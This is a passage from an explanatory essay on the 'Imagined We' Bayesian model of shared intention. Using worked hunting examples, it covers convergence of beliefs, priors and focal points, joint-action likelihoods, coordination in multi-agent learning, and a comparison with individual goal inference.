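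A third hunter makes the first step more informative. With three hunters and two prey, at least two hunters must step towards the same prey, so the prey cannot remain equally probable after the first step. If two hunters step towards prey 1 and one towards prey 2, the posterior for prey 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

### Why the copies match, and what pulls them apart

Ana and Ben both had 0.941, although they never compared their copies. The posterior depends only on the prior, the model of how the group acts, and the joint actions observed so far. If both hunters have the same prior and model and see every step correctly, they must reach the same posterior. That posterior then becomes the prior for the next update, so the copies stay identical as long as these conditions hold.

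The randomness doesn't interfere with this. Ana doesn't know which goal Ben has drawn, but neither copy uses that information. Both use only the steps that followed, which both hunters saw. The hunters can therefore draw different goals even though their probabilities are the same. Their draws match half the time when the posterior is even, 89% of the time when it is 0.941, and 99% of the time when it is 0.996.

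In one demonstration for *Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an "Imagined We"*, a later paper on the model, three Imagined We hunters face four prey. At first, the joint intention that the blue hunter infers does not match those inferred by the red and green hunters, but after a while all three settle on the same prey and catch it. Such a mismatch does not necessarily mean that the hunters' probabilities differ, because hunters with identical probabilities can still draw different prey.

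The copies diverge when any of the three conditions fails. Different priors do the least harm. Suppose Ana starts with a probability of 0.8 for prey 1 and Ben with 0.2. The probability that they split on the first step rises from 0.5 to 0.565. But if they both step towards prey 1, Ana's posterior rises to 0.985 and Ben's to 0.8, and a second such step brings Ben's to 0.985 too. Each joint step multiplies both hunters' odds by 16, so Ana's odds remain 16 times Ben's, but this soon makes little difference to what they do.

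It matters more if the hunters have different models of each other. Suppose each hunter knows their own probability of stepping towards the goal is 0.8 but thinks their partner's is only 0.6. A joint step towards prey 1 still raises its probability to 0.857 in both copies. But if Ana steps towards prey 1 and Ben towards prey 2, Ana trusts her own step more than Ben's, so her probability for prey 1 rises to 0.727. Ben reasons the same way and reaches 0.727 for prey 2. The split should have left both copies at 0.5, but it has moved them in opposite directions, and another split would push them further apart.

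Errors in perception can have the same effect. If both hunters step towards prey 1 but Ana thinks she saw Ben go the other way, she stays at 0.5 while he goes to 0.941. She could allow for such errors by giving less weight to what she sees of Ben. Suppose she misreads his direction one time in ten. The probability that she sees him step towards the group's prey is then 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, so his apparent step multiplies the odds by about 2.8 instead of 4. This adjustment is correct, but she can be sure of her own step, which still multiplies the odds by 4. If she sees Ben step towards the other prey, she now leans slightly towards the one she chose herself. If Ben makes the same adjustment, he leans towards the one he chose.

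Private information can also make the copies diverge, which is why they are limited to public information. If a hunter included something only she had seen, her copy would effectively be based on different observations from the others'.

Drawing a goal at random helps hunters recover from such disagreements. Suppose Ana's copy gives probability 0.8 to prey 1 and Ben's gives 0.8 to prey 2. If they draw their goals, they step in the same direction 44% of the time, compared with 32% if each always pursues the more probable prey. Drawing makes them slightly less likely to move together when their copies agree. In the basic example, after the first joint step, both continue towards prey 1 with probability 0.585 if they draw their goals and 0.64 if they pursue the more probable prey.

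### Testing convergence under worse conditions

The worked example is an easy case, with only two prey, an accurate model of the partner and perfect perception. In *Bootstrapping an Imagined We for Cooperation*, Tang, Stacy and colleagues (2020) tested whether simulated agents in a real-time hunting task would still converge on one target when they had more equivalent targets to choose from, only approximate models of their partners, and noisy perception. They report that the framework was robust to all three changes.

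Extending the valley example to eight prey makes the result for the number of targets less surprising. Each hunter still steps towards the group's prey with probability 0.8 and divides the other 0.2 equally among the remaining seven. Ana and Ben choose the same prey on their first step only one time in eight, but when they do, the posterior for that prey rises to 0.991 because their matching choice would be very unlikely under any other goal.

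Even a split step is now useful. If Ana steps towards prey 1 and Ben towards prey 2, each of those prey gets a posterior of 0.45 and the other six share less than 0.1. The hunters have failed to coordinate once, but their choice among eight prey is now almost a choice between two, which they already know how to handle. In real movement, two animals may lie in nearly the same direction, so that one step gives little evidence of which one a hunter is after. The same inference may then take several more steps.

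The partner-model simulation addresses a more serious worry, that the method might need an accurate model of the partner. A person never knows exactly how someone else moves or plans, so such a method would be of little use outside a simulation. If an agent's model allows its partner only two possible actions, the agent has to interpret everything the partner does in terms of those two. This makes the partner's movements weaker or misleading evidence, and the lopsided trust in the valley example shows how the copies might then diverge. Agents with approximate models still converged, which suggests that a rough idea of how a partner moves can be enough.

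Noise can also average out if the errors are independent from one step to the next. A hunter who misreads one step in ten still reads most of them correctly, and each further step her partner takes toward the same prey gives her more evidence. A persistent error is harder to correct. If a hunter always mistakes one animal for another, more observations will only make her more confident in the wrong answer.

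These simulations support the fairly narrow claim that agents who all run this loop can reach a common goal from a random start under several kinds of imperfection. The loop assumes a "we" with a single goal, so the simulations could not test whether agents would form one with a purely self-interested partner. They also did not include agents that simply share a reward, so it is hard to say how much of the success came from imagining a "we". *Exploring an Imagined “We” in Human Collective Hunting* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2022) added this comparison, along with human players.

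### Agreement without common knowledge

When the copies match, Ana and Ben both believe that "we" are after prey 1. This is not common knowledge, because the loop never computes what either hunter believes about the other's beliefs. Ana's copy includes a probability for each possible goal of "we" but does not represent what Ben thinks that goal is.

The gap is easy to miss in the basic example because both hunters can see the steps, and each can see that the other sees them. If it were also common knowledge that the hunters share a prior and a model, each could work out the other's posterior, and their agreement would be common knowledge too. But the shared prior and model are built-in assumptions that the hunters have no way to check. The hunters are much like the two neighbours who got separate notes about the new meeting time, in that both have the right information and each behaves as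 if the other had it.

The gap shows when someone makes a mistake. If Ana misreads a step and stays at 0.5 while Ben moves to 0.941, he cannot represent her uncertainty. He expects her to step towards prey 1 with probability 0.765, but the true probability is 0.5. In the valley this does very little harm. If Ana goes the wrong way, Ben sees it, the hunt continues, and their next joint step brings the copies closer together again.

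Other tasks leave less room for error. Zhao discusses the stag hunt, a standard problem in game theory in which two hunters must choose separately between hunting a stag and hunting a hare. They get the stag, which is worth more, only if both choose it, but either can catch a hare alone. Suppose each hunter's share of the stag is worth three hares. Ana then does better on average by hunting the stag if the probability that Ben will too is above one third. If her share is worth only 1.25 hares, the probability has to be above 0.8. In both cases she needs justified confidence that is high enough for the stakes, but she doesn't need certainty, let alone common knowledge.

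Ben's decision to hunt the stag is hard to justify because it depends on how likely he thinks Ana is to hunt it, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on. Common knowledge would settle this regress. The Imagined We avoids it by having each hunter ask what "we" are going to do and assume that the other is asking the same question. This makes the reasoning manageable, but it assumes what a cautious stag hunter wants to find out, which is whether her partner is thinking as part of a "we" at all.

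The lack of common knowledge is a minor problem when the hunters move in small steps, can see each other, and can recover from a mistake. It becomes serious if they must commit to a single move they can't take back, or can't watch each other while they act. Stacy and colleagues treat communication as a way to establish common knowledge, because a hunter who says what she has seen makes it mutually known. They still regard shared agency as workable without communication, as long as the members keep their versions of "we" synchronised.

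Zhao describes the "We" on which the hunters converge as a mutual agreement and a kind of social contract. The loop produces something like persistence, since Ana draws the other prey about one time in 17 at a posterior of 0.941 and about one time in 257 at 0.996. The hunters therefore become steadily less likely to abandon a hunt that is going well. For Gilbert, however, a joint commitment requires the participants to express their readiness openly, and it gives each of them standing to complain if another walks away. When Ana draws prey 2 and wanders off, Ben's update uses her departure only as evidence that "we" may have wanted prey 2 after all. His probabilities change a little, but nothing in his copy represents her as having broken an agreement.

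## The prior over group goals

Ana and Ben began their hunt by giving each prey a probability of 0.5. This kept the arithmetic simple, but hunters who can see that one animal is closer, or who went after the other one yesterday, have a reason to start with unequal probabilities. These starting probabilities are the prior, P(goal of we | environment).

In the hunting games, the prior over group goals covers only a list of prey. The choice of goals on the list matters as much as their probabilities, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no evidence can raise a probability of zero. If Ben's list has no entry for "go home", he will interpret the walk home as pursuit of whichever animal is in that direction.

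### Where the prior comes from

The simplest prior gives every possible group goal the same probability. Agents can come to agree on a goal from this starting point, as *Interactive inference* (2022) shows with a different kind of model. Two simulated agents have a joint task, such as pressing either a red or a blue button, and neither has a strong preference. They infer the joint goal by watching each other move, and their beliefs align over time. In the grid game that Stacy and colleagues used, an even prior is correct because the program picks the target at random from the items on the grid.

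In other settings, an even prior depends on what the hunters count. Suppose five deer graze together at one end of the valley and a sixth stands alone at the other. If Ana counts animals and Ben counts places, she gives the herd's end a probability of 5/6 and he gives it 1/2. Their priors differ, though both think they are being neutral.

A more informative prior uses what each goal would cost the group and what it would bring in. The soft-max rule works for goals as well as for actions:

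P(goal | environment) ∝ exp(β × group utility of the goal)

Suppose that walking 100 metres costs a hunter one unit of utility, and that the group's cost is the sum of both hunters' costs. Ana and Ben stand together, 100 metres from prey 1 and 200 metres from prey 2. The animals are equally valuable, so their value cancels out, leaving group utilities of −2 and −4. With β = 1, the prior for prey 1 is

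exp(−2) / (exp(−2) + exp(−4)) = 0.881

If both hunters then step towards prey 2, the odds for prey 1 fall by a factor of 16, from 7.39:1 to 0.46:1, which gives it a posterior probability of 0.316. The farther prey is now the more likely goal, but prey 1 is still much more probable than it would have been with an even prior, where the same step would have left it at 0.059.

The β in this formula describes how reliably groups choose the better goal, and it need not equal the β that describes how reliably hunters step towards it. With β = 3, the prior for prey 1 would be 0.998, and the hunters would need to take three joint steps towards prey 2 before it became the more probable goal. A higher value can offset a greater distance. If prey 2 were worth two units more than prey 1, the two would be equally probable under the prior. If it were worth four units more, the prior for prey 1 would be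 0.119 with β = 1.

Because these costs are the group's, the prior can favour a goal that one member would not choose alone. Suppose Ana is 50 metres from prey 2 and 100 metres from prey 1, and Ben is on the far side of prey 1, 100 metres from it and 250 metres from prey 2. Alone, Ana would prefer prey 2, and the same formula applied to her own costs gives prey 1 a probability of only 0.378. For the pair, prey 1 costs 2 and prey 2 costs 3, so the prior for prey 1 is 0.731.

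Even toddlers seem to consider a partner's effort when interpreting a request. In an experiment that Stacy and colleagues describe, an adult made a request that could refer to either of two equivalent objects. Both were the same distance from the child, but one was closer to the adult. Children fetched the object farther from the adult more often when the adult's hands were free than when they were full. This makes sense if the child reasons that an adult with free hands could have picked up the nearer object herself.

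Past joint activity is another source of the prior. A simple method is to count earlier hunts, adding one imaginary hunt for each kind of prey so that no probability starts at zero. If Ana and Ben have hunted deer in five of their last six hunts and hares in the other, the prior for deer is (5 + 1) / (6 + 2) = 0.75. Only hunts that both know about should count, for the same reason that only public information goes into the imagined mind. Strangers can get a prior from convention. If everyone in the valley goes for the upstream animal first, a newcomer who knows the custom can start with the right prior without having hunted with Ben.

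### Focal points

Ana and Ben may not have a joint goal yet, and a shared prior helps them form one. If both give prey 1 a prior probability of 0.881, they take their first step in the same direction 60% of the time, compared with 50% if they start from even odds. The prior would help just as much if they had no good reason to favour prey 1, as long as they both favoured it, so the convention could equally have been to go downstream.

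In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York City if they had not arranged a place or time. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. Each choice is a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone and that everyone can expect the others to notice, even if it is not convenient.

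A focal point can enter the prior as a bonus added to the exponent. Suppose prey 1 and prey 2 are equally hard to reach and worth the same as food, but prey 1 is the only white deer in the valley. A bonus of 2 then raises its prior probability to 0.881, the same as when it was closer. The bonus only helps if both hunters apply it. If glare keeps Ben from seeing the deer's colour, he starts at 0.5 while Ana starts at 0.881.

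People see scenes in much the same way, so vision is a good source of focal points. Li and Gao (2025), in *Latent Hierarchical Perceptual Structure Bias Coalition Formation in the Strategy of Conflicts*, argue that vision gives the rest of the mind universal, structured representations. They point to known effects: arbitrary colour labels can shape which group people identify with, and visual salience helps people coordinate. As their title indicates, they extend the idea to how people form coalitions.

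The same line of work deals with peace settlements, which are hard to reach even when both sides are suffering. *Perceptual Gestalt at War* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2024) takes up a conjecture from economics that a rallying point that both sides notice can help them settle, even if it is unrelated to the conflict. *Perceptual Grouping for War and Peace* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2022) had approached the problem through perceptual grouping, the way people see separate elements as belonging together. For example, two armies would both see a river as dividing a disputed plain into two halves. This work provides evidence about opponents and coalitions, so it supports a perceptual prior for cooperating hunters only indirectly.

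Tang and colleagues' hunting game offered little of this kind. The stags were equal-sized circles in four shades of orange, so players had to rely mainly on where the stags were and how everyone moved.

### When the hunters start from different priors

Suppose Ana starts with a probability of 0.881 for prey 1 because it is closer, while Ben starts with 0.119 because he thinks prey 2 is worth four units more. If both step towards prey 1, Ana's probability rises to 0.992 and Ben's to 0.684. Both now favour prey 1, though their probabilities are still far apart. If both step towards prey 1 again, Ben's rises to 0.972.

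That first joint step is hard to get because Ana and Ben now split 60% of the time, and a split leaves both of them where they were. The chance of five splits in a row is about 8%, compared with 3% from even odds. Cooperators with opposing priors also produce less of the evidence that would bring them together, whereas an outside observer with an unusual prior would see the same evidence as anyone else.

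The number of joint steps Ben needs depends on his prior and on how clearly the steps point to one prey. The table compares hunters who step towards their goal with probability 0.8 and hunters who do so with probability 0.6, whose movements are more ambiguous. In the ambiguous case, a joint step changes the odds by a factor of only 2.25.

| Ben's prior for prey 1 | Joint steps until he favours it: clear movement | Joint steps until he favours it: ambiguous movement |
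|---|---|---|
| 0.119 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.01 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 3 | 9 |

These are net figures, since a joint step towards prey 2 cancels one towards prey 1. Evidence will usually overcome a moderate disagreement if the hunters can watch each other for a while. But nine net steps may be too many if the deer is about to reach the trees, and hunters who have to commit to a single move have no time to gather evidence. A shared convention or focal point then helps much more than a good method of updating.

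### How a group changes its goal

Because each posterior becomes the next prior, the original prior enters the calculation only once. If the hunters multiplied in a new cost-based prior at every step, they would count their movements twice, once as evidence for prey 1 and again for having brought them closer to it.

Carrying the posterior forward also makes the group slow to switch goals. After five joint steps towards prey 1 from even odds, the odds in its favour are about a million to one. If both hunters then turned round, they would need five joint steps towards prey 2 to return to even odds and a sixth to make prey 2 more likely. They would hardly ever turn round, though, because each hunter draws its goal from these same probabilities and would draw prey 2 about once in a million steps.

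*Joint Commitment in Human Cooperative Hunting through an “Imagined We”* includes a demonstration in which a hunter controlled by the Imagined We model plays with two people. Early in the hunt, the model's hunter chases the same prey as the red player. It happens to switch to another animal just as the green player joins the red player's chase, but it later settles on the same prey as the people.

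The rigidity comes from assuming that "we" have one goal for the whole hunt. The changing-goal model that Baker and colleagues tested on single agents drops this assumption, and the same change works for a group. Let ε be a small probability that the group chooses its goal afresh at each step:

next prior = (1 − ε) × posterior + ε × starting prior

With ε = 0.05 and an even starting prior, five joint steps towards prey 1 raise the posterior for prey 1 to 0.998, close to its maximum. One joint step towards prey 2 then lowers it to 0.696, and a second lowers it to 0.120, so the hunters recognise a change of goal in two steps instead of six.

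This makes them somewhat less steady. However well the hunt is going, each of them now draws the wrong prey about one time in 37. A larger ε would make them more responsive but also more easily distracted. The right value also depends on the length of a step, since a 5% chance of a new choice every second leads to far more new choices than a 5% chance every hour.

A constant ε still works badly in one important case, when the group's goal becomes impossible. Suppose prey 1 swims across a river and is out of reach. Even if the hunters replace the starting prior with one based on the new costs, the next prior for prey 1 is still about 0.95, so they will probably keep running towards the river and treat their own running as further evidence. The persistent goal described by Levesque and his colleagues suggests a better rule, because an agent drops such a goal once it believes the outcome is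 impossible. Under that rule, ε would be close to zero during an ordinary chase and close to one when everyone can see that prey 1 is out of reach.

### Whether there is a group at all

All these priors answer the question of what "we" are after, given that there is a "we". How probable it is that Ana and Ben are a group in the first place is a separate matter, with its own prior and its own update:

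P(group | actions) ∝ P(actions | group) × P(group)

The Imagined We fixes P(group) at 1. Tang and colleagues say that they assume cooperation, and they defend this with Tomasello's view that cooperation differs in kind from competition. Their model starts once everyone is ready to commit. The assumption is reasonable in their game, where all three hunters earn a point whenever any of them touches a stag. It is a mistake in a general account of how people interpret each other, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1.

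To see the error, suppose Ana steps towards prey 1 five times in a row while Ben steps towards prey 2 each time. In the basic valley example, every split leaves the probability of each prey at 0.5, so both hunters conclude that they are a group that hasn't yet settled on a prey. But five such splits are about 256 times more probable if each is hunting alone, with a fixed goal that was equally likely to be either animal. If Ana began 90% confident that they were a group, she should now be about 3% confident.

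Agreement is much weaker evidence for a group than disagreement is against one. If both hunters step towards prey 1 five times, this is only twice as probable if they are a group, because separate hunters would want the same animal half the time anyway. Ana's confidence that they are a group would rise from 90% to about 95%. With eight equally attractive prey, agreement would be about eight times as probable for a group, since a coincidence would be less likely. Searle's people running to the shelter are an extreme case, because the rain gives everyone the same goal whether or not they are a group.

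Setting P(group) to 1 also fixes who belongs to the group. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their model always treats the three hunters as one unit, whereas people may have left two hunters to control one stag and sent the third after another stag. Models that infer teams and sub-tasks also put a prior on how agents are divided among them.

In the stag hunt, a hunter who takes the group for granted can end up with nothing to eat. Suppose Ben will go for the stag with probability 0.95 if he thinks of himself and Ana as a group, and with probability 0.1 if he does not. If Ana takes the group for granted, she expects him to join her with probability 0.95. If she gives only a 0.7 probability to his thinking of them as a group, she expects him to join her with probability 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.695. When her share of the stag is worth 1.25 hares, she needs a probability above 0.8 to hunt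 it, so at 0.695 she should catch the hare.

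## The likelihood of joint behaviour

To judge whether Ben is hunting with her or just near her, or which animal "we" are after, Ana has to know how probable their movements would be in each case. For this, Bayes' rule uses the likelihood, P(joint action | joint goal, state), which is the probability that a group with a given goal would do what its members have just done. In the valley, the likelihood was 0.8 or 0.2 for Ana's step times 0.8 or 0.2 for Ben's because, unlike in many cooperative tasks, the right step for Ana did not depend on what Ben did.

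### From a group plan to a probability

A planner first works out Q, which is how well the group can expect to do if it takes a particular joint action now and follows the best plan afterwards. Soft-max choice then turns these values into probabilities:

P(joint action | joint goal, state) = exp(β × Q) / (sum of exp(β × Q) over all joint actions)

To catch the deer in the dead-end lane, one hunter should chase it while the other blocks the exit. If both chase, the deer slips past them, and if both block, nobody drives it out. Either hunter can take either role. A complementary pair of actions has one more unit of utility than a matching pair, so with β ≈ 1.39, as in the valley, each complementary pair gets four times the weight of a matching pair.

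| Ana | Ben | Weight | Probability under a joint plan | Probability for two unrelated hunters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chases | Blocks | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Blocks | Chases | 4 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Chases | Chases | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Blocks | Blocks | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |

The last column describes two hunters who have nothing to do with each other and each chase half the time.

The joint formula gives the same answer as a product of individual policies when the group's utility is a sum of one term for each hunter, because exp(β × (a + b)) = exp(β × a) × exp(β × b). This was true in the valley. In the lane, the value of blocking depends on whether the other hunter is chasing, so the utility doesn't split this way.

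### Evidence that only the pair provides

Ana chases half the time in both columns, and so does Ben. Observing each hunter separately therefore gives no evidence about whether they are working together, but every observation of the two together does. A complementary pair of actions is 0.4 / 0.25 = 1.6 times as probable under a joint plan as under independent action, so three in a row multiply the odds of joint action by 1.6³ = 4.096. Starting from an even prior, the probability of joint action rises to 0.615, then 0.719, then 0.804.

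Three complementary pairs in a row are still fairly weak evidence of a team, because unrelated hunters would produce them one time in eight. A matching pair, which a real team produces in one of every five observations, multiplies the odds of a team by 0.4. Raising the probability of a team to 0.95 would take about 15 observations of a real team on average.

*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search* has a more everyday example of the same structure. The best menu is vodka with pickles 10% of the time and milk with cereal the other 90%. If one person picks the drink and another independently picks the food, each with the right frequencies, 18% of the meals will be vodka with cereal or milk with pickles.

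The example in the lane depends on the hunters trading roles. If Ana always chased and Ben always blocked, they would look the same as two unrelated hunters with those habits. Unrelated hunters with fixed habits would complement each other half the time by luck, so even a thousand observations could only about double the odds of joint action relative to this explanation. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a game with the same structure, in which two players get a reward only if they choose different actions. They prove that two players who share one random policy can earn at most half the possible reward on average, whereas players with separate policies can learn to earn all of it by settling into one of the two solutions. Separate policies can therefore explain a successful division of labour, but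 they can't explain coordinated switching.

The joint form also helps to tell one group goal from another. The Imagined We uses it for this purpose because it assumes that the group exists. Suppose two hunters can trap a deer behind a thicket by going round opposite sides, or reach and lift a heavy log there only by going round the same side. With the probabilities from the table, each hunter goes left half the time under either goal, so one hunter's direction alone doesn't distinguish the goals. If they go round opposite sides, the probability that their goal is the deer rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

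### Acting on a joint plan separately

A real controller would produce a complementary pair of actions in the lane 80% of the time. Ana and Ben can't do this at first, even if they agree about the deer. In the version of the model that Tang and colleagues tested, each hunter draws a joint action from the joint policy and carries out their own part. Ana might draw "Ana chases, Ben blocks" while Ben draws "Ben chases, Ana blocks", and then they both chase. Because they draw separately, their behaviour is not yet joint even though their likelihood is, and each of the four pairs has a probability of 0.25, as if they were strangers.

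Tang and colleagues contrast their method with earlier models that turn a joint policy into an individual one by averaging over what the others might do. For a single move with a given goal, the two methods are equivalent, because drawing a pair of actions and keeping only one's own gives each action the same probability as averaging over the partner's actions. The methods differ in inference, where each hunter in the Imagined We compares the whole joint action with what the group would have done.

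Engineers who train teams of artificial agents run into the same limit. *A Cordial Sync* (2020) illustrates it with two agents who play a version of rock-paper-scissors against an adversary that can see their joint policy in advance. Their best policy is to show matching hands, using each hand a third of the time, but agents who choose independently at those rates match only one time in three. According to *Action-Graph Policies* (2026), more training does not help, because no set of independent policies can represent such a distribution. The paper's main examples are tasks in which an exact number of agents must act. If exactly one of three hunters must block, and each blocks independently with the same probability, the best probability is 1/3, which produces exactly one blocker only 44% of the time.

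In a long hunt, the state usually breaks the tie. If Ana drifts towards the exit, the plan in which she blocks becomes better than the one in which Ben does. Suppose it is worth one unit more than the reverse, which is still worth one unit more than a matching pair. Separate draws then give a complementary pair 65% of the time, compared with 91% under a real controller. This gap shrinks as their positions make the roles more obvious.

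Another solution is for the agents to take turns choosing. Fu and colleagues describe an *auto-regressive* policy, in which one agent chooses first and the next chooses with knowledge of that choice. Ana chases with probability 0.5. If she does, Ben sees this and blocks with probability 0.8, which restores the joint probability of 0.4. The method requires every agent to know the earlier agents' choices before it acts.

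### Counting one's own action as evidence

In the Imagined We, Ana treats her own step as evidence of what "we" want, although she knows she took it to pursue a goal she drew at random. Her step contains no information about what Ben wanted when he took his.

This makes her overconfident if Ben isn't responding to her. Suppose a ridge hides them from each other, and Ana updates on her own steps alone. Two steps towards prey 1 raise her probability for prey 1 from 0.5 to 0.941. Each step shifts the probabilities from which she draws her next goal, so if she carries on, chance alone will make her practically certain of one prey or the other, with equal probability of each.

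A stubborn partner causes a similar problem even when his actions are fully visible. Suppose Ben has decided on prey 2 and ignores Ana, who is already nearly certain that "we" are after prey 1. Each steps towards their own target 80% of the time. Ana's update counts both players' steps as evidence, and these cancel out on average, so she can go on misjudging Ben for a very long time. If she left out her own steps, each of his would cut her odds for prey 1 by a factor of about 2.3 on average.

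A corrected likelihood would treat Ana's action as given and ask only how well it predicts Ben's:

P(Ben's action | Ana's action, joint goal, state)

This makes no difference in the lane. If she chases, Ben blocks with probability 0.8 under a joint plan and 0.5 otherwise, so the factor is still 0.8 / 0.5 = 1.6. In the valley, however, a joint step towards prey 1 raises her belief only to 0.8 instead of 0.941.

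The correction gives a better inference about Ben, but it can make the pair coordinate worse. Suppose both hunters adopt it and then split, with Ana going towards prey 1 and Ben towards prey 2. Ana now gives prey 2 a probability of 0.8, and Ben gives prey 1 the same. Each defers to the other, like two people trying to pass in a corridor, and the chance of another split is 56%. Under the original rule, both would have stayed at 0.5, and the chance of another split would have been 50%.

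A better reason for Ana to count her own step is that Ben has seen it and will update on it too. Her step then helps her forecast his next move, even though it gives her no information about his last one. So Ana should count her own step when Ben can see her and is likely to take notice, and leave it out when he can't see her. The model's restriction to public information already implies the visibility condition, but Ana would have to infer whether Ben takes notice.

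### Assuming one goal for everyone

The likelihood also assumes that all the hunters are pursuing the same goal, which is often false until they have agreed on one. After a first joint step towards prey 1, Ana's copy compares only two possibilities, that both hunters were after prey 1 or that both were after prey 2. But they drew their goals separately, so there were also two mixed cases, in which each hunter was after a different prey. An outsider who knows this would assign a probability of only 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to both having drawn prey 1, and a total of 0.32 to the mixed cases.

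A corrected likelihood would include a probability, *c*, that the hunters have already settled on a common goal:

P(joint action | state) = c × P(joint action | one shared goal) + (1 − c) × P(joint action | separate goals)

Each term averages over the possible goals, and the last one lets Ana's goal differ from Ben's. The table shows the resulting probability that both hunters are after prey 1, assuming that their goals stay the same for both steps.

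| Initial probability of a common goal | After one joint step towards prey 1 | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the Imagined We) | 0.941 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | 0.814 | 0.956 |
| 0 | 0.640 | 0.886 |

Ana and Ben might be willing partners who haven't yet chosen an animal, so *c* is different from the probability that they are a group at all. The value of *c* should start low when there are many equally good prey and rise as the hunters move together. If *c* is 0.5, one joint step raises it to 0.576.

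The overconfidence is greatest early in the hunt and grows with the size of the group. With three hunters, a two-to-one split in favour of prey 1 gave that prey a posterior of 0.8. If the hunters had drawn their goals separately, the probability that all three were after prey 1 would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128.

The mistake does little harm when every hunter makes it, since acting as if they agree leads them to agree. The corrected version would be safer for a hunter who must commit fully after the first few steps, or whose partner isn't reasoning about a "we", but it requires more computation. With three hunters and four prey, it has to consider 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations of goals instead of four.

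### Planners and their cost

Fu and colleagues note that the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Looking ahead adds even more possibilities to consider. The table is based on an assumed nine actions per hunter.

| Hunters | Joint actions at one step | Sequences of two joint actions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 81 |
| 2 | 81 | 6,561 |
| 3 | 729 | 531,441 |
| 5 | 59,049 | about 3.5 billion |

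Soft-max needs a value for every joint action, including those the group didn't take, because its denominator sums over all of them. The planner also has to compute these values separately for each possible goal. If the utility were a sum of individual terms, three hunters with nine actions each would need only 9 + 9 + 9 = 27 values per goal, rather than 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. The joint form takes more computation because it represents the dependence between hunters, which is also why it is informative.

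The first Imagined We simulations used a tree search, which starts from the present state and tries out joint actions, then tries further joint actions from each state they lead to. Because the search can't follow every branch to the end of the hunt, it stops after a few steps and uses a learned value, which estimates how promising a state is based on earlier practice.

Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) reduce the computation in another way in *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions*. In their game, a human and a robot fetch one of four gems from a maze with locked doors, and an observer infers which gem the team wants from what the human tells the robot and what both do. Their planner has the two take turns, so it compares one agent's moves at a time and can discard a bad move before considering the replies. It searches for the most efficient route to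 each gem only from the states that the observer sees, and reuses the results of earlier searches. The likelihood is a product with one term for each agent's action. The terms all come from a single plan for the team rather than two separate policies, and each depends on a state that already includes the other agent's last move.

In the hunting game of Tang and colleagues, the hunters can push in any direction with varying force, so there is no finite list of joint actions to search. The researchers used MADDPG instead. Training is slow, but afterwards the one-prey policy produces a move almost at once, and a hunter facing four prey can apply it to each in turn without retraining. However, Fu and colleagues point out that methods with a separate policy for each agent imply a joint policy that is a product of the individual ones. The hunters can still learn complementary roles, because the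 networks train together and respond to where everyone is. But a product of individual policies can't represent a plan in which one of two hunters must block but either could do it. Dividing the goal into sub-tasks also reduces computation, because the planner doesn't have to consider every combination of everyone's moves.

### When the model of the group is wrong

The accuracy of a likelihood depends on its planner and its β. If Ana assumes that β is 3 when it is 1.39, she expects the team to make far fewer mistakes than it does. In the lane, three complementary pairs would raise her probability that they are a team from 0.5 to 0.874 instead of 0.804, but one matching pair would then lower it to 0.396. With the correct β, it would fall only to 0.621. Too high a β makes her too sure while things go well and too quick to reject a real team after one mistake, while too low a β makes her learn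 slowly.

In the symmetrical valley, a wrong β changes how confident Ana is but not which prey she favours. In less symmetrical cases, it can also change which prey she favours. Suppose Ben makes a move that is one unit worse than the best move for catching a deer, and his other seven moves are hopeless. The alternative goal is a hare in a closed pen, for which all nine moves are equally good at this point, so the move has a probability of 1/9 = 0.111 if the goal is the hare. If the goal is the deer, the probability is 0.269 with β = 1, which makes the move evidence for the deer, but only 0.047 with β = 3, which makes it evidence for the hare.

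Errors in the plan itself can be harder to notice. Say Ben has hurt his ankle and Ana doesn't know. Her plan for the deer has him chase it while she blocks the exit, but he sensibly stays at the exit himself. She may take this as a sign that "we" want something else, and because his ankle gives him the same reason to stay at every step, further observations will strengthen her mistake. To correct it, she would have to consider that Ben might be unable to run, and so infer something about him as well as about "we".

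## Shared intention and individual goal inference compared

Ana misread Ben's behaviour at the exit because she was modelling "we" and had no separate model of Ben. In many theories of cooperation, each agent instead infers what the partner wants or will do, and there is no joint goal. If these theories predict the same behaviour as the Imagined We, people may be able to cooperate without thinking of themselves as a "we".

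### Four ways to cooperate

| Approach | What Ana infers | How she acts |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | What Ben wants, and so what he will probably do | Does what serves her own goal best, given that forecast |
| Recursive modelling | What Ben wants and what he expects of her, to some depth | Best-responds to a partner who is responding to her |
| Assistance | What Ben wants | Adopts his goal and helps him reach it |
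| Joint goal | What "we" want | Plans for both of them and does her part |

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026) works through a case of best response. Zoe wants to meet Ali after work but doesn't know which bar he will choose. He chooses by soft-max, and a bar's utility for him is its quality minus its distance from his workplace. Zoe's utility is 10 if she meets him and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose the nearer of two bars has a utility of 2 for Ali and the farther one has a utility of 1. With β = 1, he goes to the nearer bar with probability 0.731, so Zoe's expected utility is 7.31 if she goes there and 2.69 if she goes to the other. She almost always picks the nearer bar, and they meet about 73% of the time. If she finds him there, she can infer where he probably works and use this the next evening. Ali doesn't need to know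 that she is looking for him.

If Zoe and Ali are looking for each other, Zoe's forecast of Ali's choice has to include his forecast of hers. An *interactive POMDP* extends the partially observable decision problem to such cases by giving each agent beliefs about the other agents' beliefs as well as about the world. This nesting could go on forever, so a *cognitive hierarchy* ends it with a level-0 player, who doesn't reason about others and may choose at random. A level-1 player best-responds to level 0, and each higher level best-responds to the levels below it.

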